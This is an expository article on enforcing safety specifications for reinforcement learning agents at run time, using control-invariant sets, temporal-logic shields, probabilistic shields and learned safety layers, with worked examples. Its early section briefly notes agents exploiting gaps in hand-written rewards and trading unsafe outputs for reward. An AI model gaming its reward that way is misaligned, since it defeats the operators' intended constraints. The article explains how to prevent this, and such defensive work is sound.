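# Constrained optimisation at run time for reinforcement learning agents

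## What it means to enforce a specification at run time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, and receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it comes to favour the behaviour that earns high scores. Engineers have trained agents this way to fly drones and cool data centres. In such settings, there are usually things the agent must never do or must always do. A specification is a statement of such a rule that is precise enough for a program to test.

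Engineers can try to train an agent to follow a specification, but they can also enforce the specification at run time, as the agent acts. To do this, they place a separate component, the safety filter, between the agent and the world. The filter passes permitted actions through unchanged and alters any others, often by solving a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action that is closest to the proposed one or promises the most reward. An engineer can design such a filter without knowing anything about the task, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac point out in *The Safety Filter* (2023), a review of the field. A filter can also supervise a human, as automatic ground-collision avoidance does with aircraft pilots.

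### Why the reward is not enough

The standard mathematical description of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less than early ones. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and not on anything earlier. At each step the agent observes s, picks an action using its policy π (the learned rule that maps states to actions), collects the reward and arrives in s′. Training adjusts π to raise the expected value of

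r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A designer who wants the agent to stay out of some region can subtract points from that sum for entering it, but this doesn't forbid entry, and the agent will still enter whenever the gain elsewhere is larger than the penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of deep learning in general. A language model that must produce no unsafe responses may end up producing a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, although nobody specified that trade-off. Lowering the penalty relaxes the requirement, but to an outsider it looks like routine tuning. Their criticism applies only to non-negotiable requirements; they think penalties may be better for soft preferences.

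Sometimes no fixed set of reward weights will lead an agent to satisfy its constraints. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places, a base and two regions to monitor. From the base the agent can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can do this exactly by choosing between its two options with a coin toss at every step. Suppose instead that it maximises a reward of one point per step at the base and λ points per step in a region. If λ is above 1, the best plan is to enter one region and stay there. If λ is below 1, the best plan is to return to the base after every visit, which leaves half the time for two regions that need two thirds between them. If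 λ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward gives the learner no reason to find the right one. Giving the two regions different rewards only makes the agent abandon the one with the lower reward. The paper instead keeps changing the weights while the agent runs, raising the reward for whichever region it has neglected.

That example concerns shares of time, but many safety rules forbid something outright. With a large enough penalty, the best policy may well comply with such a rule, but the agent still has to learn that policy. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways this can fail. A hand-written reward can omit a detail that the agent then exploits. Even a correct reward guarantees nothing about states unlike those in training. The agent may also learn to be safe and ignore the task. And because an untrained agent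 tries forbidden actions along with all the others, it breaks the rule in the course of learning the penalty. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026), which trains policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, also starts from the observation that standard algorithms do not guarantee that a policy respects its constraints, either during training or after deployment.

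### Limits on actions and limits on states

An action constraint limits the action itself, for instance the torque that a motor may apply. Checking it takes one comparison and no knowledge of the world. A state constraint limits where the system may go. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give the lane of a self-driving car as an example. The agent does not choose its next state directly, so to check a state constraint before acting, the filter needs a model of what follows:

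next state = f(state, action, disturbance)

where the disturbance stands for wind, worn parts and whatever else the model leaves out. If f is wrong, the check can be wrong too. This may be part of the reason that, as Brunke and colleagues observe, engineers typically treat limits on actions as hard and sometimes let limits on states be soft.

Some specifications become state constraints only once the state includes an extra variable. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what the battery holds. Adding the remaining charge to the state makes this a state constraint. The same work distinguishes explicit constraints, which have a formula a program can evaluate, from implicit ones, where the system is too complex for an accurate formula and the filter has to rely on a learned function.

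Prediction matters even when the rule is simple. Suppose a car is 9 m from a wall and driving towards it at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by 5 m/s². The specification requires only that the car not touch the wall. The car has not yet violated it, but no available action can prevent a violation, because stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, which here is 100/10 = 10 m. Even with the brakes fully on from this instant, the car hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 5 × 9), or about 3.2 m/s.

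*Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the fact that actions that appear to violate nothing can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. The solution is to test whether the car can still stop before the wall, which is true in fewer states than "not touching the wall". If v is the car's speed in m/s and d is its distance from the wall in metres, the car can still stop exactly when v² ≤ 10d. Full braking preserves this inequality because each metre of braking lowers both v² and 10d by 10. At 9 m, the inequality allows a speed of at most √90, or about 9.5 m/s, so the car at 10 m/s can no longer stop in time.

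A set Ω is control-invariant if, for every state in Ω, at least one permitted action leads to a next state that is also in Ω. If disturbances matter, that action must keep the next state in Ω for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. When Ω also contains no forbidden state, an agent that starts in Ω can obey the rule for all time by checking only that each action keeps the next state in Ω.

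Finding a control-invariant set is easy. The states in which a car is parked form one, since a parked car can stay parked, but a filter built on that set would never let the car move. The goal is therefore to find the largest such set. Hsu and colleagues report that the general numerical method for computing it becomes unworkable beyond about six continuous state variables, and a walking robot has many more. Practical methods therefore use a smaller set. With control barrier functions, for example, the sign of a single function of the state determines whether the state is in the set.

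### Four responses to a forbidden action

Suppose the car is further back, at 10.5 m, still moving at 10 m/s, and the filter runs every 0.1 s, holding each action until the next run. The policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². That would put the car at about 9.5 m and 10.2 m/s, which is outside the set. Coasting would also take it outside. The inequality permits only braking at between about 2.5 m/s² and the maximum of 5 m/s².

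The filter could block the action, which means discarding it without choosing a replacement. A control loop still applies some action, however, and Krasowski and colleagues note that it is usually the one with every component set to zero. For this car, zero acceleration means coasting to 9.5 m at a speed that needs 10 m to stop. Blocking works only where inaction is permitted. A program that blocks the deletion of a file, for example, can safely do nothing afterwards.

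Action replacement substitutes a permitted action that need not resemble the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues found two versions in the literature. One picks a permitted action at random, and the other switches to a fallback policy, a controller known or believed to keep the system safe. The obvious fallback here is full braking, so the car brakes at 5 m/s² whatever action it replaces.

Action projection substitutes the closest permitted action, in this case braking at about 2.5 m/s². In general, for a proposed action a in state s, the filter solves

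minimise dist(a, â) over all actions â, subject to φ(s, â) = 1

and executes the solution. Here dist is some measure of distance between actions, and φ is a function that returns 1 for actions verified as safe and 0 for the rest. If the proposal is already permitted, the minimum distance is zero and the action goes through unchanged. Often the condition on φ takes the form of explicit inequalities. For the car, with â as acceleration, they are

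(10 + 0.1â)² ≤ 10(9.5 − 0.005â) and â ≥ −5

where the first says that the next state lies in the control-invariant set and the second is the limit of the brakes. One is a state constraint that has become a condition on the action by way of the model; the other was an action constraint all along. When the inequalities are linear in the action and the distance is the ordinary squared one, the whole thing is a quadratic program, a well-understood type of problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

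Action masking removes the forbidden actions before the policy chooses. The policy then selects its own braking rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s², and its choice is not corrected afterwards. When the list of actions is finite, the usual method sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others to sum to 1. Verification is harder for masking than for replacement, because the filter must work out a large part of the permitted set in every state rather than check one proposed action.

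Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible one for separate commands such as "open the valve" and "start the pump". It also needs at least one permitted action, or the problem has no solution; keeping the system inside a control-invariant set ensures that there is one. The projection must be solved at every step, which can take a lot of computation for robots with many joints. *FAITH* (2026) trains a neural network to approximate the solution for such robots, but the filter's guarantee then holds only up to the network's errors.

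The closest permitted action may still be a poor one. After braking at 2.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car is exactly on the edge of its control-invariant set, where the only permitted action is full braking. A driver who thought further ahead would have braked harder or earlier. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) makes the general point that projection minimises the distance between the proposed and executed actions without accounting for long-term performance. The alternative is to choose the permitted action with the highest Q(s, a), a learned estimate of all the reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. In theory this can give the best policy that obeys the constraints, but the optimisation is generally non-convex, so a solver can get stuck at an action that is better than its neighbours but far from the best.

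### A yes-or-no test can look far ahead

The simplest filters use a per-action check, a yes-or-no test of one proposed action. If the action fails, the filter blocks or replaces it. The function φ above takes only the current state and the proposed action as inputs, but Krasowski and colleagues stress that it may still take more than the next state into account.

There are two common ways to build in the foresight. An engineer can compute a control-invariant set beforehand, as with v² ≤ 10d, so that the test at run time only has to look one step ahead. Alternatively, the filter can simulate the proposed action for one step, followed by the fallback policy, and accept the action if the simulated system reaches a state known to be safe without breaking a rule on the way. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot exploring a building for which it has no map. Its filter rejects any action after which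 the robot could not brake to a halt inside the free space it has already seen, and brakes instead. If the robot starts at rest in free space, the filter can keep operating this way indefinitely, because whenever a new action fails the test, the braking plan that passed one step earlier is still available. Shields, which designers derive from a logical formula and a finite model of the environment, also check each action using foresight computed in advance.

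Checking and projecting can use the same φ, so they do not differ in how far ahead they look. A check decides whether an action is acceptable and leaves the choice of substitute to another rule, whereas projection produces an action. The choice of φ affects how often the filter interferes, because a sound test never approves an unsafe action but may reject safe ones. For example, a simulation that considers only braking will reject a manoeuvre even if the robot could escape by swerving.

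### How strong the promise is

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways to state mathematically that an agent obeys a specification. Here they are grouped by strength into three categories, which are close to the three safety levels that Brunke and colleagues define.

The weakest requirement is a limit on average cost. Each violation incurs a cost, and the expected total over an episode must not exceed a threshold ξ: E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ ξ. Designers usually use this limit when they build the constraint into training. Suppose each unsafe step costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1. A policy that takes one unsafe step in every tenth episode meets the limit, and so does one that takes ten unsafe steps in every hundredth episode and none in the others. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement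 Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such formulations "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures".

A bound on probability is stricter about what it counts. It requires that the whole episode be free of violations with probability at least 1 − δ:

P(s_t is safe for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

The two guarantees are related because the probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to replace a probability bound with a conservative limit on the expected number. A bound on the probability does not imply the same bound on the expected number, and Mestres and colleagues likewise treat the two as not equivalent. It also matters whether the probability bound covers the whole episode or each step separately, as in Brunke and colleagues' version. If each step is independently safe with probability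 0.999, a policy completes a thousand steps without a violation only about 37% of the time.

The strongest guarantee is that no violation occurs under any disturbance within stated bounds. Hsu and colleagues consider a probability bound appropriate for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional failure may be tolerable, but not for self-driving cars, where the rare events that a statistical assessment misses can be the ones that matter.

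A guarantee of no violations still depends on the model. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything the real system might do, and they consider provable safety out of reach where no such model exists. In the car example, the set v² ≤ 10d assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs 12.5 m to stop. A filter that still assumes 5 m/s² will allow that speed 10 m from the wall, and the car will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking. An engineer who expects rain can build the filter on 4 m/s² instead, which gives the set v² ≤ 8d. The guarantee then holds on both wet and dry roads, but on dry roads the car has to slow down earlier than it needs to.

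## Checking each action: shields built from temporal logic

A few lines of algebra gave the control-invariant set for the braking car, but rules about the order and timing of actions are harder to treat that way. For instance, a valve may have to stay closed for three seconds once it has closed, which no inequality in the current water level can express. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses a method from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct. Its algorithm takes a rule written in temporal logic and a finite model of the environment, and computes in advance which actions are acceptable in each situation. The result is called a shield. Two members of the team had proposed shields for conventional control systems in 2015. The 2017 paper, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, applied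 one to a learning agent.

### Writing down a rule about time

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. It adds a handful of time operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". X p means that p holds at the next step, G p that it holds at every step from now on, F p that it holds at some step, and p U q that p holds until q does. If a step lasts one second, the valve rule becomes

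G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The part inside G means that if the valve is open now and closed one second from now, it is also closed two and three seconds from now. G makes this condition apply at every moment of the run.

Shields are built for safety specifications, and this formula is one. Every violation of a safety specification shows up after finitely many steps, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A valve that closes and reopens a second later has permanently violated the rule. "The drone eventually arrives" is not a safety specification, because a drone that has circled for an hour may still arrive.

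### From the formula to a table of permitted actions

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the construction with a 100-litre hot-water tank. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's own task is to save heating energy, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

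With a smaller tank, the whole calculation can be done by hand. The level is a whole number of litres and must stay between 1 and 9. Each second, it rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 litre if the valve is closed.

The algorithm first translates the formulas about the valve into an automaton, which is a finite list of memory states with a table giving the next state for each input. Six states are enough to track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been so for one second, two, or three or more. Switching too early leads to a seventh state, the error state. The algorithm then pairs each of the six states with each of the nine water levels, which gives 54 positions.

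These positions define a game between the controller and an opponent that represents the environment. Each second, the controller chooses a valve setting, and the opponent then chooses any change in level that the model allows. The controller loses if the level leaves the range or the valve switches too early. The algorithm works backwards from these losses. At 8 or 9 litres, with the valve open for only one or two seconds, the controller cannot guarantee safety, because closing the valve breaks the valve rule and keeping it open may add 2 litres. The same is true at 1 litre with the valve closed for only one or two seconds. A second pass adds the positions from which the opponent can force one of these: 6 or 7 litres with the valve open for one second, and 2 litres with the valve closed for one second. A third pass adds nothing, so there are 9 losing positions. The other 45, from which the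 controller can stay safe for ever, are called the winning region. An action is permitted if it leads into the winning region whatever the opponent does.

| Time at current setting | Winning levels (litres) | Permitted next setting |
|---|---|---|
| Open, 1 s | 1–5 | Open |
| Open, 2 s | 1–7 | Open |
| Open, 3 s or more | 1–9 | Open up to 7 litres; closed from 4 litres |
| Closed, 1 s | 3–9 | Closed |
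| Closed, 2 s | 2–9 | Closed |
| Closed, 3 s or more | 1–9 | Closed from 2 litres; open up to 3 litres |

If the agent proposes to close the valve at 5 litres, the shield allows it when the valve has been open for three seconds and blocks it when the valve has been open for one. The shield checks a single action, but the automaton's state records everything about the past that the rule depends on. The same method works for the example in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a rule against choosing a given action three times in a row, where the automaton only has to count up to two consecutive choices of that action.

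The game for the full-size tank has 602 positions, and its shield follows the same arithmetic. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow can add 6 litres. It keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds of full outflow can remove 3 litres.

The winning region is the largest control-invariant set of the finite model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in Communications of the ACM, note that the backward search finds it in time proportional to the size of the game graph. Because it is the largest such set, the shield interferes no more than necessary. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then bring about a violation. The shield doesn't take into account how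 likely that violation is, so it can block an action even though the water level might well stay the same for three seconds. The search can also find that the winning region is empty. If the small tank had an upper limit of 6 litres, opening the valve could cause an overflow from any level, every position would be losing, and no shield would exist.

The guarantee covers only environments that behave as the model allows. If the real tank does something outside the model, such as filling at 3 litres a second, the construction moves to what the paper calls a paradise state, which counts as a win for the controller whatever follows. This makes sense in the proof, because the guarantee doesn't cover such environments. But a shield built exactly as described then permits all further actions, just when an operator would probably most want it to restrict them.

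### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield masks the forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A post-posed shield comes after the choice and replaces the chosen action if it is forbidden.

Könighofer and colleagues find a preemptive shield easy to set up when the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several popular algorithms do, and potentially difficult otherwise. A post-posed shield only overwrites outputs, so an engineer can attach it to almost any policy, including one that is already trained. However, careless overwriting can slow the agent's exploration and make it unclear which action earned which reward.

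In the basic post-posed shield, the substitute is an "arbitrary but fixed" permitted action, chosen in advance for each position. To give the agent more influence over the choice, the paper lets it submit a ranked list instead of a single action. The shield executes the first permitted action on the list and picks its own substitute only if none of the listed actions is permitted.

Both designs assume that the agent receives the shield's memory state along with its ordinary observation. If it received only the level, closing the valve at 5 litres would sometimes work and sometimes not, and the agent could not predict which. With the memory state included, the shield and the environment together form a Markov decision process, so learning algorithms that converge on such processes still converge. For a post-posed shield, the rule for choosing substitutes must also stay fixed over time.

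### The original experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four kinds of task. In the first, a robot had to visit coloured regions in a set order in two grid worlds. In a 9×9 grid it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps; in a 15×9 grid it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds respectively. Only the unshielded robots received negative rewards, which marked violations. In the larger grid, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best path. Robots that submitted a single action or were penalised learned worse paths.

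The second task was a simulated car circling a block in a 480×480-pixel world, with a neural network choosing among eight headings. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the third task, the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing early without any rescued divers. The game score was about the same with and without the shield. In the water tank, agents reached the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

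These results show that the method works when the model is right, but they show little about what happens when it is wrong. The models of both grid worlds were exact. In *Seaquest* the agent learned from the screen image, but the shield took its inputs directly from the simulator's internal state, whereas a real submarine would have to get them from sensors. The faster learning is perhaps more surprising, and Könighofer and colleagues report it again for a delivery drone that must avoid a second drone. They built their shield on the assumption that the second drone is trying to collide. Over five runs the shielded agent had no collisions and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, because the shield already handled the hard part, avoiding the other drone.

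### Allowing a small risk

A shield that forbids every action with any chance of disaster may leave little to do. If wind can always push a drone into a building, however rarely, the drone may have to stay far from all of them. Probabilistic shields put the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) back into the model and tolerate some risk. In the version that Könighofer and colleagues describe, the designer picks a horizon of h steps and a limit ε. The algorithm computes the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps,

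x_h(s) = min over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · x_{h−1}(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, and x is 1 in unsafe states and x₀ is 0 elsewhere. An action passes if its own sum is at most ε. The horizon has to be finite because a mishap that has a small chance of happening at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

In a second drone demonstration, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings but slightly farther from them, and it received more reward than with no shield or with ε at 0. With ε at 0, it took the longer route around the buildings.

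However, even if a shield limits the risk of each action, the risk over a whole run can exceed that limit. For example, an agent might choose at each step between a harmless action and one with an 8% chance of disaster, under a limit of 10%. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. If the agent takes the risky action at four steps in a row, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%. Könighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but accept it because the alternatives tend to be too restrictive or hard to compute.

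Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both keep every policy within a limit on the probability of disaster and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose that chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability, that on each side it can act safely or cause a disaster, and that the limit is 50%. A policy that is reckless on only one side meets the limit, but one that is reckless on both sides always causes a disaster. When the agent is on the left and proposes the reckless action, the shield cannot determine whether the agent would also have been reckless on the right. If the shield blocks recklessness on either side, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit, and if it blocks neither, it lets through the policy that is reckless on both.

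Heck and colleagues keep the limit. Their online shield at first permits only the safest actions. After each episode it adds choices that the agent proposed, provided that the worst policy it would then permit still meets the limit. In a drone-delivery task with a limit of 20%, a reward-seeking agent without a shield failed 24% of the time. An earlier type of shield, which blocks an action only if it is much riskier than the safest available, blocked nothing, so the rate stayed at 24%. A shield that tolerated no avoidable risk permitted 21% of the agent's actions. The online shield permitted 54% and kept the failure rate at 16%. It was slower, at about 700 checks a second against 2,700, but still fast enough for many uses.

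Another solution is to make the agent declare its plans. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds a risk budget to the state. With every action, the agent declares a budget for each possible next state, and the probability-weighted average of these budgets may not exceed its current budget. In the left-right example, it could declare a budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, which averages 0.5. The shield then permits reckless actions on the left and forbids them on the right. The declared budgets supply the missing information, and the limit provably holds for the whole run, both during and after training.

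All of this assumes the probabilities are known. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from samples and computes the shield for the worst values within a confidence interval. When samples were few, shields built on the plain estimates often missed the required safety level. The worst-case shields met it, but with too little data the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield existed. *ProSh* (2025) uses a learned estimate of risk instead of a model, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

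Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, recompute the shield as the agent gathers data. They found that a cautious shield could block whole regions because the agent had never visited them, so they let the agent's random exploratory moves (5% of steps) bypass the shield. This helps the agent learn but gives up strict safety during training.

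Their experiments also show that a shield's effect depends heavily on its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy ended unsafely with probability 40.1%, the same as without a shield. A horizon of 100 steps reduced that probability to zero, but the reward fell by almost half. In another environment, where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, lengthening the horizon from 6 steps to 200 cut the risk from 47.1% to 1.5% but nearly eliminated the reward.

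### Size, abstraction and the choice of substitute

Each added component multiplies the number of states in the game. One valve with a three-second rule needs six memory states, so ten such valves need 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, not counting the water levels. Longer formulas also add states. In the worst case, the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Designers keep the game manageable by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety. For a version of Pac-Man, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall dropped the coins, each of which would have doubled the number of states, and still had more than 100,000. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that current methods can handle billions of states and warn that real applications may need far more.

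The model must also be finite, but positions and speeds are continuous. The car's shield therefore recorded only whether each wall was closer than 60 pixels. A shield built on such a coarse model has to allow for everything the real car might do within each category, so it tends to forbid more than necessary. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead build shields for continuous states and actions, which they consider essential for real robots. Both approaches still depend on perception. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can ensure that the system never enters a state marked "collision", but not that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

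Goals such as "the drone eventually arrives" remain hard for a shield to enforce. A shield can keep arrival possible by stopping the drone from draining its battery too early. To make sure the drone arrives, the shield would have to take over at some point, but whenever it did, the agent might still have gone there by itself.

Finally, the construction does not define a closest permitted action. This hardly matters for the tank, since a rejected setting leaves only one alternative. The car had eight headings, which the winning region sorts into permitted and forbidden. Nothing in the formula, the model or the game records that a neighbouring heading is a smaller correction than the opposite one, so an arbitrary substitute could be either. Könighofer and colleagues suggest replacing a rejected action with a similar one, but the designer then has to supply a measure of similarity from outside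 the logic. The ranked list needs no such measure, but it orders actions by the agent's preference, which may be close to random early in training. It also works best when there are few actions. If the agent steers by a continuous angle, it can rank only a few of the possible angles, and all of them may be forbidden.

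## Correcting an action with a learned linear model

A shield can sort eight headings into permitted and forbidden, but an agent that sets a thrust, a valve opening or a steering angle has infinitely many possible actions. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) at the Technion and Google DeepMind proposed a way to correct such actions without a formal model of the environment. They had in mind systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below their limits even while the agent is learning. Operators often have logs of these systems, but the logged actions come from a mixture of human decisions and complicated software that nobody can describe mathematically. The method therefore uses only single steps from the logs: the state, the action taken, and the next sensor reading.

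A neural network learns from these steps how actions affect the reading. Dalal and colleagues add a final stage to the policy, which they call a safety layer. It uses the network's output to find the action closest to the policy's original action that keeps the predicted reading within its limit.

### Predicting the signal

A safety signal is a measured quantity, such as a temperature, that must not exceed a limit C. If c(s) is its value in the present state s, the model for the next state s′ is

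c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

Here g(s) is a list of sensitivities, one for each component of the action a, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that raising the matching component by 1 raises the next reading by 0.5. The network computes g from the state, so the same valve movement can have different effects in different states. In any one state, though, doubling the action doubles the predicted change.

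Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared difference between predicted and recorded readings. For each of their test tasks, Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions, and a network with 10 hidden neurons was enough. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, the network's predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer built on it worked less well. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than a low prediction error.

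### The smallest sufficient correction

If the policy proposes action p, the safety layer solves the quadratic program

minimise ½‖a − p‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)·a ≤ C

where ‖a − p‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the components of a and p. With several signals, there is one such inequality for each.

For a single signal, a short derivation replaces the solver. If the proposal violates the inequality, the solution lies exactly on the limit, since any action with room to spare could still move closer to p. The standard technique is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ, which cannot be negative:

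½‖a − p‖² + λ(c + g·a − C)

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = p − λg. The correction therefore runs along g, the direction in which the signal changes fastest, and only its size is still unknown. Substituting this into c + g·a = C gives

λ = (c + g·p − C) / (g·g)

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, the layer sets λ to zero and leaves the action unchanged.

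Suppose the signal is 0.6, its limit is 1, the sensitivities g are (0.5, 0) and the policy proposes (1.6, 0.4). The predicted signal is 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. Dividing this excess by g·g = 0.25 gives λ = 1.6. The corrected action is (1.6 − 1.6 × 0.5, 0.4) = (0.8, 0.4), and its predicted signal is 1. The second component stays the same because it has no effect on the signal. With sensitivities of (0.3, 0.4), both components would change, to about (1.31, 0.02).

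The calculation takes three lines of code. It is differentiable almost everywhere, so a training algorithm can pass gradients through it. When there are several signals, the layer computes λ for each and applies only the correction with the largest λ. This gives the exact solution if at most one constraint is active, meaning that at most one limit forces a change.

Dalal and colleagues had first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as input. No formula gives the closest safe action for such a network, so they had to search for it by gradient descent at every step. The search found safe actions, but it was slow, needed careful tuning and could stop at a local optimum.

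### The ball and the spaceship

The experiments used four simulated tasks. In two, the agent set the velocity of a ball, on a line or in a cube, to follow a target that jumped to a new place every two seconds. In the other two, it fired the engines of a spaceship to reach a fixed target, either in a corridor or in a diamond-shaped arena. Touching a boundary ended the episode.

Dalal and colleagues trained agents with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on its own, with a penalty for coming near a boundary, and with the safety layer. They tried six widths for the penalised zone and used the best one for each task. They ran each version with 10 random seeds per task. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode, and they counted how many evaluation episodes ended at a boundary.

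With the safety layer, there were no violations in any of the 40 runs. With the penalty, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every width, and the best width varied across tasks with no clear pattern. The safety layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents that had it learned to reach the target.

The count leaves out the 1,000 random episodes per task that trained the model, some of which could end at a boundary. Dalal and colleagues compare these endings to a conservative controller taking over a plant before it reaches the real limit. The design of the tasks also contributed to the faster learning. The spaceship earned a reward only at the target, and every collision sent it back to a starting position, so an agent that never crashed had far more chances to find the target.

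### A full program for a robot arm

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, applied a similar correction to an industrial robot arm with six joints. They too found penalties hard to set. In a simulated two-joint arm, a penalty of 20 points for a collision was so low that the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the arm stayed near its starting position and did not move to the targets.

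OptLayer also finds the closest permitted action, but it solves the full quadratic program with any number of linear constraints. The six-joint arm had 56 constraints, of which 36 were upper and lower limits on each joint's position, velocity and torque, and 20 prevented collisions. The team took the joint limits from the manufacturer's description files and drew simplified outlines of the arm's parts by hand to compute distances, rather than learning the constraints from data. The solver is an interior-point method, which improves an initial guess step by step. It usually converged in about five iterations, but the team always ran ten.

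Over 7,000 episodes in simulation, the arm without OptLayer learned to reach its target but not to avoid collisions. With OptLayer it never collided, and each step took 64 milliseconds instead of 60. On the real robot, the unconstrained policy knocked over a balloon on the way to its target, while a policy trained and run with OptLayer went around it. The team then trained the real arm from scratch for six hours with a cake as the obstacle, and the arm never touched it.

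The closed-form layer of Dalal and colleagues needs neither a solver nor hand-written physics, but it relies on a learned model and assumes that only one constraint is active. Pham and colleagues say their own method is limited by the difficulty of writing down the constraints and by its dependence on cameras and other sensors to locate obstacles.

### Harder tasks

*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2023) compares the safety layer with several other methods on six simulated tasks. It also proposes a new method, the Unrolling Safety Layer (USL). The table gives the percentage of steps that violated the specification after training had converged, averaged over five seeds.

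| Task | No safety method | Safety layer | USL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.3 | 12.7 | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 12.9 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor flying a circle | 48.4 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.4 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.6 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving in traffic | 3.8 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

The safety layer reduced violations in every task, though only slightly among the hazards, and violations remained far above zero in most tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to errors in the linear approximation and to the fact that the layer corrects for only the next step.

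Zhang and colleagues' set-up also put the layer at a disadvantage. In all six tasks the safety signal was 1 during a violation and 0 otherwise, so it gave no warning beforehand. Dalal and colleagues had designed the layer for physical quantities that change smoothly, such as the distance to a wall, which shrinks before a collision. Zhang and colleagues chose the binary signal deliberately, because designing a smooth one takes knowledge of each task and is sometimes impractical. With a well-designed signal, the layer might do considerably better than the table shows.

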